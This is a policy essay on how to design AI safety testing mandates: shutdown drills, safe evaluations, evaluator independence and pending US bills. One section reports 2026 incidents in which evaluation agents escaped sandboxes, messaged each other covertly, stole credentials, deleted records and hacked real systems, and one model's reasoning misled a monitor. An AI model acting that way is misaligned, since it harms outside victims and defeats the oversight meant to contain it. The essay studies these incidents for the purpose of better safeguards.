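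A developer could meet a rule that counts only days by letting the model sit idle. The rule should instead set a minimum amount of work for automated tests and a minimum period of access for human specialists. The developer should also record when the testers received the version it planned to release, how many hours they worked on it, and when it set the launch date. An inspector could then check whether the developer based the launch date on the tests or fitted the tests to a date it had already chosen.

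### A kill switch with no test

Testing shutdown interrupts service more clearly than testing any other function. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), also deals with shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its experimental models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26.

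The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the text that Lieu published, directs the Department of Homeland Security to write rules within 90 days of enactment. The rules would require large AI companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a model from answering, cut off users and shut the model down. After a serious incident, the department could order a company to use that capability. The company would carry out the order itself, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses, so the government would have no switch of its own.

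Nothing in the bill's published text requires a company to test the capability, either before release or periodically. The department would verify a shutdown only after it had ordered one and the company had reported that it was done. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a page that urges people to phone their representatives, incorrectly says the bill requires testing before deployment. The bill does call for voluntary standards on how to shut a model down, which might include drills. The department might argue that nobody can "maintain" a capability without testing it, and add a test to its rules. A company could dispute that reading in court, so Congress should settle the point in the bill.

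Other provisions would also work badly without a test. A technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This rule is sensible when a company has to look for faults, because the company can report a failed drill without fear of a fine. But under the bill as published, the 30 days never start for a company that doesn't look. The bill also requires a company to obey an order only "as soon as practicable", which gives a tester no time limit to measure against.

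The third provision requires a company to report a "covered incident", such as a model sabotaging a shutdown command, but not if it happens during "structured testing". A drill might fall within that exception, and the company would then have no duty under the bill to tell anyone that a model had resisted shutdown during the drill. Broadband Breakfast also questions whether the bill would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, since it began in an internal evaluation of a model that OpenAI had not released.

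Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objects to the bill on other grounds. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that companies might do only the minimum the government asks, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". He also doubts that the government could act fast enough to stop a cyberattack. A test would not resolve that doubt, but it would reduce the first problem, because a working shutdown is a much better minimum than a written statement that one exists.

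### A clause for shutdown drills

A developer doesn't have to take its whole service offline to test most of its shutdown system. Large services run many copies of a model, called replicas, in several regions, each with its own data centres. The developer can stop one region while the others carry on. A clause could read as follows:

1. The developer must hold shutdown drills every three months, stopping one region at a time, and must cover every region within a year. If the model runs in only one region, the developer must stop one group of replicas at a time.
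2. The staff on duty must use the emergency route, with the normal control software switched off. At least one drill a year must take place at night, without warning to those staff.
3. Every copy in the region must stop within 15 minutes of the order. This includes copies in internal use, copies that a cloud company runs for the developer, and any tasks that AI agents have already started.
4. Someone who does not operate the service must confirm from the data centres' own power, network and computing records that no copy is still running, whether or not it appears on the developer's list. The region must stay offline until this check is complete.
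5. If a copy keeps running after 15 minutes or is missing from the list, the drill fails. The developer must correct the cause and repeat the drill within 7 days. Until it passes, the developer may not start additional copies of the model anywhere.
6. The developer may postpone a drill once, by up to 14 days, if stopping the region would endanger people who depend on the service. The next drill stays due on its original date.
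7. The developer must report any sign that the model interfered with a drill to the regulator within 72 hours.
8. Before a model's first release, and again when the developer retires it, the developer must stop all copies everywhere at once by the emergency route.

The numbers in the clause are starting points. A developer with eight equal regions would run two drills every three months. During each drill, the other seven regions would carry about 14 percent more work, which should be manageable at a quiet hour. A fault in one region's equipment could stay hidden for a year, but eight drills a year would check anything the regions share, such as the emergency command and the staff's authority to use it.

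The eighth paragraph adapts the nuclear practice of testing during planned shutdowns by placing tests before a model's release and at its retirement. There are no customers to disturb before release, and most have moved to a newer model by retirement. Tests at these times can reveal faults that a drill in one region cannot.

| Possible fault | Drill in one region | Stopping all copies before release or at retirement |
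|---|---|---|
| The emergency command does not reach one region | Finds it when that region's turn comes | Finds it if the model runs there at the time |
| A copy is missing from the list | Finds it if the copy is in that region | Finds it if someone checks the records of every region |
| The command system cannot stop every region at once | Misses it | Finds it if the model runs at full scale |
| Recovery software restarts the model in another region | Misses it | Finds it if the software is switched on |
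| Managers hesitate to turn off a product in heavy use | Misses it | Misses it |
| Hospitals or other users have no substitute | Misses it, because other regions serve them | Misses it, because few users remain |
| A thief runs a stolen copy | Misses it | Misses it |

Recovery software in cloud services commonly treats a stopped copy as a breakdown and starts a replacement elsewhere. This keeps customers connected during a regional drill, but in a real emergency it could undo the shutdown within minutes. A developer might pass every regional drill without discovering this problem.

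To rehearse switching off a product that millions of people are using, the developer can give the manager on duty a realistic incident report at an awkward hour and ask for a decision. A drill can't fully reproduce the real decision, but it may show that the manager has to wake someone else before deciding.

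## Make the tests themselves safe

Besides interrupting production, a test can cause an accident, wear out the equipment, or leave a safety function switched off afterwards. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster happened during a test of a safety system.

### The turbine test at Chernobyl

A reactor needs cooling water even after it shuts down, and the pumps that supply it run on electricity. If Chernobyl's fourth reactor lost outside power, diesel generators would take over, but only after a short delay. The designers expected the still-spinning turbine to power the pumps until then. The reactor entered service at the end of 1983, before anyone had shown that this would work. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the plant tested it in 1985, but the voltage fell too quickly. Engineers planned to repeat the test with new voltage regulators on April 25, 1986, when the reactor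 was due to shut down for maintenance.

*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, revised the first official explanation of what happened next. The electricity grid's controller asked the plant to keep supplying power that afternoon. This delayed the test by about nine hours and left it to the night shift, which had little time to prepare. Soon after midnight, the reactor's power fell almost to zero. The operators could raise it to only 200 megawatts of heat, where the reactor was unstable. The plan called for at least 700, but they went ahead. They pressed the emergency shutdown button 36 seconds after the test began. This inserted control rods whose graphite sections at first sped up the reaction in part of the core, and the reactor exploded. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months.

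Experts disagree about how directly the test caused the explosion. The IAEA report argues that as the turbine slowed, the pumps it powered delivered less water, more steam formed, and the reaction sped up. But an article in Nuclear Engineering International says that the flow fell by only 10 percent and that the automatic controls compensated. If so, the design of the control rods deserves more of the blame. On either account, the operators kept the reactor running in an unstable state to do the test.

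The planners had treated the test as mainly electrical, and no independent safety body had examined the state the reactor ended up in. The operators did not know that the test could make the reactor explode, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*.

### Wear from testing

The spinning turbine was also meant to spare the diesel generators some of the wear caused by very rapid starts, according to *Chernobyl*, a magazine article on the Soviet account of the accident. US plants had the same problem with wear, and their tests were adding to it.

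NRC's *Item B-56 Diesel Reliability* gives the reason for testing these engines so hard. A review found that they started on only about 94 percent of demands, while the goal for new plants was 99 percent. If two generators fail independently, both will fail on 36 of 10,000 demands at 94 percent reliability, but on only 1 of 10,000 at 99 percent. The regulator's guidance therefore called for more frequent tests after failures. A plant with no more than one failure in its last 100 tests had to test monthly. One with four or more had to test every three days, and a plant with 94 percent reliability could expect six failures per 100 tests.

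Many of these tests were fast cold starts, which NRC's *Fast Cold Starts of Diesel Generators* (1983) defines as rapid acceleration and loading without first lubricating and warming the engine. In 1984 the NRC told plants that its staff had found such tests wore engines out prematurely, and asked them to do fewer. A notice the following year described engines that had failed long before the end of their design lives. The NRC did not know the exact causes but had reason to believe that its testing requirements had made existing problems worse. Failures at a plant could lead to more tests, which caused more wear and then more failures.

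The NRC later revised its guidance to eliminate cold fast starts and reduce the extra testing after failures. By the time its staff described the revision, reliability across the industry had reached about 98 percent, although better maintenance may account for much of the improvement. In 1994 the agency also proposed removing the accelerated schedule from plants' technical specifications (Grimes, 1994, *Forwarding of Proposed NRC Generic Letter Regarding Removal of Accelerated Testing*).

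A gentler test is less realistic, because in an emergency nobody has time to warm the engine. MP&L, a Mississippi power company, suggested a compromise in its reply to the 1984 letter. It would lubricate the engine before every planned start, except for an occasional cold fast start. A drafter can likewise require frequent gentle tests and rare realistic ones. If a rule requires more frequent testing after a failure, it should do so only for the gentle tests.

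### A switch that a test could disable

On the night of December 10, 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. A gauge showed staff the level, and a separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow automatically if the tank got too full. Both failed, according to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official report by Britain's regulators. Petrol overflowed, and the vapour exploded soon after six the next morning, injuring more than 40 people. Five companies were later convicted and ordered to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to the HSE's *Buncefield response*.

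The switch had a test lever. After a test, the technician had to padlock the lever in its working position, or it could drop and disable the switch. Human Factors 101's *Buncefield, 11 December 2005* notes that the supplier did not explain the padlock's importance to the installer, the maintenance contractor or the site operator. The padlock was missing. A bulletin from IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, adds that the switch had passed its maintenance tests, although operating staff did not trust it.

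The interval formula assumes that a test causes no faults. Suppose that technicians leave a function disabled after a share q of tests. Each mistake stays hidden until the next test, so these mistakes add about q to the unavailability, however long the interval is. For the function whose best interval was 26 days, unavailability was 0.63 percent. If technicians forget to restore it after one test in 100, the figure rises to about 1.63 percent. Testing more often doesn't reduce this addition, because each test is another chance to make the mistake. A second person who catches nine out of ten of these mistakes reduces the addition to 0.1 percentage points.

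Even this assumes that the next test reveals the mistake. At Buncefield, raising the lever at the start of a test could temporarily correct the fault, so the test might have passed again. The technician therefore needs to record the lever's position before touching it.

### AI agents that attacked real systems

Evaluations of hacking ability can be dangerous because testers switch off a model's safeguards and ask it to break into something. The targets are usually simulated, but in 2026 agents being tested by three organisations attacked real ones. The primary accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026); Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which the company corrected in September; and the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body.

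| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Closed, but agents found unknown software flaws | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Scale | Dozens of Hugging Face servers, another outside service and OpenAI's own research systems | Seven runs in four incidents | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| How the tester found out | Security alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion | Search of old records after OpenAI's disclosure | General security monitoring on July 28, three days after the activity began |
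| Known harm | Agents took login credentials and limited private data | Agents took credentials and user data, and deleted records; harmful software ran on 15 outside systems | None found; a volunteer rejected the harmful code |

OpenAI had warnings before the breach. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, after agent activity caused an outage, the security team opened an investigation and closed one route. Evaluations resumed before the people in charge understood how the agents had been communicating, and by July 8 agents were online again. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

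The choice of tasks also contributed, because an impossible task gives a persistent agent a reason to look outside the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. AISI found that some of its instructions had wrongly led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution.

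At Anthropic, the agents were told they had no internet access, but an outside evaluator's environment was connected by mistake. The company later admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on this one barrier. It had also generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. Its July search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which agents had breached real organisations. A reviewer reading a random 1 percent of those runs would have had about a 6 percent chance of seeing any of the six.

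That search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. After finding it in August, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. In July, the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training, but in September it concluded that the models had also dismissed evidence that their targets were real and taken harmful actions to finish their tasks. It still believes none of the incidents would have occurred in a properly sealed environment.

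AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and testers could measure what a capable attacker might achieve. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Seventeen of the 19 actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes follow-up tests in which Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent. A test that is acceptably safe with one model can therefore be dangerous with the next, even if the testers change nothing else.

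### When making tests safer means testing less

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first evidence of a breach. The internal pause was brief, but external cyber evaluations of unreleased models stopped for "several weeks", according to Reuters. They had resumed under new rules by August 31. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some higher-risk training. OpenAI also delayed training runs.

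Stopping was right because the owners of the real systems had never agreed to take part. But for up to 39 days, outside specialists could not test how dangerous Anthropic's new models were at hacking. That gap would matter little for a model that had a recent result and was tested every three months. It would matter more for a model awaiting its first evaluation, because there would be no earlier result to rely on.

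A mandate should let a tester stop a dangerous test immediately without penalty, but the test should still be required. Until it is complete, the developer should not release the model or give it new permissions inside the company. Otherwise, a developer could avoid an inconvenient test by declaring it unsafe. In the meantime, testers can use a sealed environment with fewer tools. If a model does badly there, the result should count as inconclusive.

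### Clauses for the mandate

**Hazard review.** Before a developer uses a test method, someone who understands the whole system should examine what could happen if each barrier failed. At Chernobyl, this review would have needed a reactor specialist as well as electrical engineers. The review should set the conditions under which the test may run, and the test must stop if they are no longer met. If a minimum power of 700 megawatts had been strictly applied, the Chernobyl test would have been cancelled. For AI agents, the conditions should include a list of permitted targets, a limit on running time, and confirmation that each task can be solved by permitted means. The developer should repeat the review for every more capable model and whenever the tools or network access change.

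The review should also consider whether the test is worth its risk. An NRC study of reactor tests recommended that designers of new reactors plan for safe testing from the start. An AI developer can do the same by building evaluation systems with no route to the internet.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the test environment's containment before every evaluation. The tester first lets the model try to escape under close supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment. Anthropic also wants boundaries written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the model has no access may be false. A legal rule should require at least two barriers that work even if the model disobeys. If a test needs the internet, the network itself should allow only listed addresses.

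**Authority to stop.** One person on duty must be able to end the test without asking a manager, and that person should not be responsible for meeting the launch date. When one of its most severe alerts fires, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That limit is reasonable for people, but it starts only when an alert arrives, so software should monitor every run and block clear violations immediately.

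The stopping rule should rely on network records and what the model does, because the model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning described the real systems as simulated. A second person should have to approve any restart, and must first see an explanation of the cause. Under that rule, OpenAI could not have resumed its evaluations in July until it understood what the agents had been doing.

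**Notice to those at risk.** Anthropic identified its first three incidents by July 24 and contacted the affected organisations on July 27. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Stolen credentials work until someone cancels them, so the tester should have to warn a victim within 24 hours of finding credible evidence, even if the investigation has barely begun. It should warn other organisations testing the same model just as quickly. AISI's agents acted between July 25 and 28, after Anthropic had found its breaches but before it made them public. If a test could affect a cloud provider or another known outsider, the tester should also tell them in advance and give them a number to call.

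**A second person should check that safeguards are restored after a test.** They should inspect the system itself rather than just sign the first person's checklist, which could contain mistakes. At Buncefield, they would have looked for the padlock. For an AI system, they should send the live service a harmless request that the filters ought to block, to confirm that the filters are back on. They should also cancel test accounts and passwords and look for anything the agents left online. In AISI's tests, later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind, so this check should happen between runs as well as at the end.

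A testing mandate should expressly require developers to report harm caused by tests, along with near misses. The AI Kill Switch Act's exception for "structured testing" could exclude some of the incidents that a regulator most needs to know about. The developer could send a first report within 72 hours and a full one within 90 days, and should have to correct either if new evidence appears. Anthropic's September revision shows why a quick report should not be treated as final.

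The law should specify what the full report covers, including the earliest warning and any safeguard that was switched off. Security specialists criticized *Addressing Recent Incidents* by Irregular, the evaluator whose environment Anthropic had used, and one told The Record that it was "full of excuses". OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the part of its incident from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May. Anthropic later agreed to give METR access to records from outside the period of its incidents, and the law should guarantee every outside investigator the same access.

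## Choose who tests and who pays

A tester who gains from a pass can usually report one by choosing easy test conditions or leaving out bad readings. A mandate therefore has to specify who runs each test, who chooses the tester and who pays.

### Four possible testers

On an oil rig, the operator's own crew runs the tests, and government inspectors witness only a few of them. Outsiders could hardly run the daily tests of an AI filter either. So the drafter has to choose which tests to assign to someone other than the developer, and to whom.

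| Tester | Knowledge | Access | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the system best, but may overlook its own mistakes | Full | Gains from a pass | Can test every day |
| Outside firm the developer hires | Has often seen rival systems | Whatever the contract allows | Hopes to be hired again | Few specialists |
| Outside firm the regulator assigns | Same | Whatever the law guarantees | The developer can't replace it | Same few specialists |
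| Government body | May have secret information about threats | Whatever the law guarantees | No sales to protect, but politicians may interfere | Depends on its budget |

The two outside firms could be the same company with the same staff and differ only in their incentives. A field experiment in India measured the effect of that difference.

### When plants could not choose their auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily need a yearly audit by an outside firm. The factory traditionally chose and paid the auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator's help and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

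The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common fund, at a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent technicians later repeated some of the readings at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

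Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly under the new one, so a lack of skill can't explain the false reports.

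Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the rest. If emissions follow a bell curve, a cut of that size would make the median plant cleaner than about 58 percent of plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. A simple calculation suggests why they work well together. Suppose an evaluator expects $10 million from a client over the next few years, and a bad report would raise the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points. Reporting honestly then costs the evaluator $3 million on average. If someone rechecks one report in ten and always catches a false one, the evaluator would have to lose $30 million each time it was caught to cancel the gain from lying. Random assignment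 removes most of the $3 million because the client can't drop the evaluator, so occasional rechecks with modest consequences may then be enough to deter lying.

### When testers compete for customers

Competition usually pushes businesses to give customers what they want, and a car owner who takes an old car to an emissions test mainly wants it to pass. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million such tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Owners could choose any licensed garage, and the state restricted the price, so garages had few ways to attract owners other than passing their cars.

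Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. New garages seemed to use leniency to win business.

The study used existing records, not an experiment, so something else about busy areas could explain part of the pattern. But the lost customers support the paper's explanation, because strict garages lost more of them when owners had other garages to choose from.

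### A market with few buyers and few sellers

Frontier AI has only a handful of developers and perhaps a dozen organisations able to test their models in depth. With so few evaluators to choose from, competition of the kind seen in New York is a smaller problem than the size of each customer. A garage that fails one car loses a tiny part of its income, whereas an evaluator with five equal clients loses a fifth if one leaves. An evaluator could therefore be under heavy pressure to be lenient even without competitors. Nonprofit evaluators funded by donations avoid some of this pressure, but they still need developers to give them access to their models.

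Gujarat's common fund would be easy to apply to frontier AI because it works with any number of firms. Random assignment is harder when there are few qualified evaluators. If only three organisations can test for biological weapons risks and one already advises the developer, the regulator has two to choose from, and a developer with the right to reject one could pick the other. In a small market, the regulator may need to rotate evaluators deliberately and let developers object only on the basis of stated conflicts of interest.

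Rechecks need the most adaptation. Gujarat's technicians could repeat a reading with an instrument, and the limit was a number. An evaluator who wants to please an AI developer can stop looking for weaknesses a little early or describe a worrying result as inconclusive, without inventing a number. There are also too few assessments to recheck only a sample. With ten a year, a 10 percent recheck would cover one, and some evaluators would go years without being rechecked. A regulator could instead have a second team repeat a randomly chosen part of every assessment, such as one attack on one filter, using the first team's records to match its effort.

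### What an evaluator needs to see

An independent evaluator with poor access can miss the same fault as a dependent one. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about it, and time.

With "black-box" access, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. "Grey-box" access also shows them some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. "White-box" access is complete and lets evaluators retrain the model.

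These differences affect what a test can find. Suppose a model would name the right ingredient for a poison 1 percent of the time. An evaluator who asks 100 times has a 37 percent chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities for the next word could see the 1 percent after asking once, if the ingredient is a single word. Retraining a model that refuses to help can show whether it could help if someone removed its refusals.

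Time varies just as widely. Some evaluators have had more than 20 working days, but Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper combines the three parts into levels:

| Access level | What the evaluator gets | When it may be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
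| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

The EU's Code of Practice provides for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, and the access levels are an attempt to do so. A drafter could cite them, but should require AL3 for any test that can block a release, because a developer will otherwise argue that its latest jump in capability was not large enough to require it.

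Developers object that deep access could expose their secrets. The worry is reasonable in a small market, where the same evaluator may work for a rival next month. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk with measures common elsewhere, including temporary accounts, reading rooms on company premises and logs of every file opened. These measures also add work for the developer's security staff, which is a good reason to set the terms in law instead of negotiating them before each release.

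### Testing a model and auditing a company

Unlike the model tests discussed so far, an audit examines the company, which can fail even if its model passes. For example, an evaluator might correctly find that a model is unable to help with a biological weapon, while an auditor finds that the company tested a version from March and released one from June.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that auditors use confidential information to check a company's safety claims, systems and practices. The audits would include internal deployment, security and how managers make safety decisions. The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence readers should place in an audit.

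An AAL-1 audit matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits go further, but nobody can yet carry them out. An AAL-4 auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

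A company that wanted to deceive an AAL-1 auditor today could hand over a safer version of its model than the one it deploys, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner in the laboratory than on the road. The auditor might notice the switch but could not guarantee that they would. A law should require every audit report to state its assurance level, so that readers do not mistake a check of the company's paperwork for proof that the company told the truth.

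An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with a list of its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. They recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers. They also want standard contract terms, to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and an urgent search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, which gives them an interest in creating demand, but the safeguards they propose would restrict their own employers too.

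### Who holds the test questions

An outside evaluator can also keep its questions secret. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to explore how secrecy affects benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare models.

The simulation contains six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each model has a true level of ability in six areas, such as coding and safety, but nobody in the simulation can see that level. Each benchmark weights these areas differently. Over 40 monthly rounds, the developers learn which investments raise their scores, while customers judge the product by what they need. In some runs, language models make the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator, and in others fixed rules do.

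The simulation measures the gap between a model's benchmark score and how well the model serves the customers whose needs are closest to that benchmark. Keeping the questions and scoring weights private narrowed the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden version rewarded. For example, if a hidden safety test gives most of its marks for polite refusals, developers may still infer this from their scores and train for politeness.

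The authors call their model a generator of hypotheses, and part of the gap follows from how they built it. The simulation did not test who should pay evaluators. It supports a modest point for drafters, that someone must regularly compare secret tests with harm in real use. The evaluator who wrote the tests shouldn't be the only one to do that.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Both also signed the voluntary White House accord that month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that companies pledged in the accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

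Anthropic began with METR, which had already reviewed its risk reports. Six METR employees now have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the removed material.

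Other evaluators have worse terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish. Those terms are poor for one of the most dangerous risks on the list, although Anthropic says it will consider better ones after this review.

OpenAI announced four evaluators on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. A Transluce team will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

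The fourth evaluator, Apollo Research, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

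Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and the logs are unclear, Apollo can't report it. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers at least know that information is missing.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but critics say the company has not delivered it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to staff. None of them can read the company's internal messages. Apollo can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, unless Apollo involves the company first.

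OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, and accepts that the programme may satisfy the White House accord. He argues that it falls short of Altman's earlier, stronger pledge, and he seems to be right, judging by the published terms.

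He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Any assessment fee would be far smaller. Conflict-of-interest rules usually cover shares and past employment, but in this market they should also require an evaluator to disclose takeover talks with a company it assesses.

These programmes have given outsiders more access than most earlier evaluations did. But both companies chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms, which experts see as a threat to independence, according to CNA. Reuters had reported days earlier that the two companies initially sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. An evaluator that insisted on better terms might not have been given access.

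### What Congress has proposed

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require outside checks. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees that day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

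The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) grew out of a discussion draft that its sponsors released in June. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes one kind of licensed organisation that would both audit developers' compliance and judge whether their safety frameworks were good enough. However, the bill's published text separates the two jobs.

| Check | Who is covered | Who approves the evaluator | Question | How often |
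|---|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | CAISI, by licence | Did the developer comply, and is its framework good enough? | Twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Nobody, though the auditor must have shown competence | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Yearly |
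| FRONTIER Act, assessment | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The Commerce Department, by licence | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? | At least every six months |

The figures for the draft's coverage and timing come from Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The sponsors also planned to bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

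The split is an improvement, because a developer can follow a bad framework perfectly. But the developer selects the evaluator for both checks. It may also pay the yearly auditor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result and neither party has a financial interest in the other. Those conditions would not have stopped the false reports in Gujarat, where an auditor had to worry about the next contract as well as the current fee. The licensed verifiers do the more important job, but the bill's section on assessments has no rule about paying them. It leaves conflicts of interest and the disclosure of funding to regulations that the Commerce Department would write.

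The choice of verifier matters more because of the bill's standard, which accepts safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could agree on the chance of a disaster and still reach opposite verdicts because one expects the model to cure more diseases. A developer that can choose between them doesn't need a dishonest verifier to get its safeguards accepted, because it can pick the one who expects greater benefits.

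Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this approach and promotes it, argues that competing verifiers will keep up with the technology better than fixed rules would. This approach relies on the government to revoke the licence of a verifier whose work turns out badly. The bill provides for this, unless the verifier had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. It also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct, so their main risk would be losing the licence. But officials might well hesitate to revoke a licence if only three verifiers existed, because doing so would remove a third of the country's capacity.

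Other parts of the bill are much stronger. A verifier can demand unredacted records and access to systems and staff, and its report must describe any serious limit on that access. OpenAI's list of approved employees would be hard to defend under these rules, although the company could try to call it a security measure. The verifier sends each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate the wording before the government sees it. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and officials can review redactions that seem too broad. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must report this within seven days.

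The department could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, which is the bill's closest equivalent to the rechecks in Gujarat. But these assessments are optional, and an agency short of money would probably order them only when it already suspected a problem.

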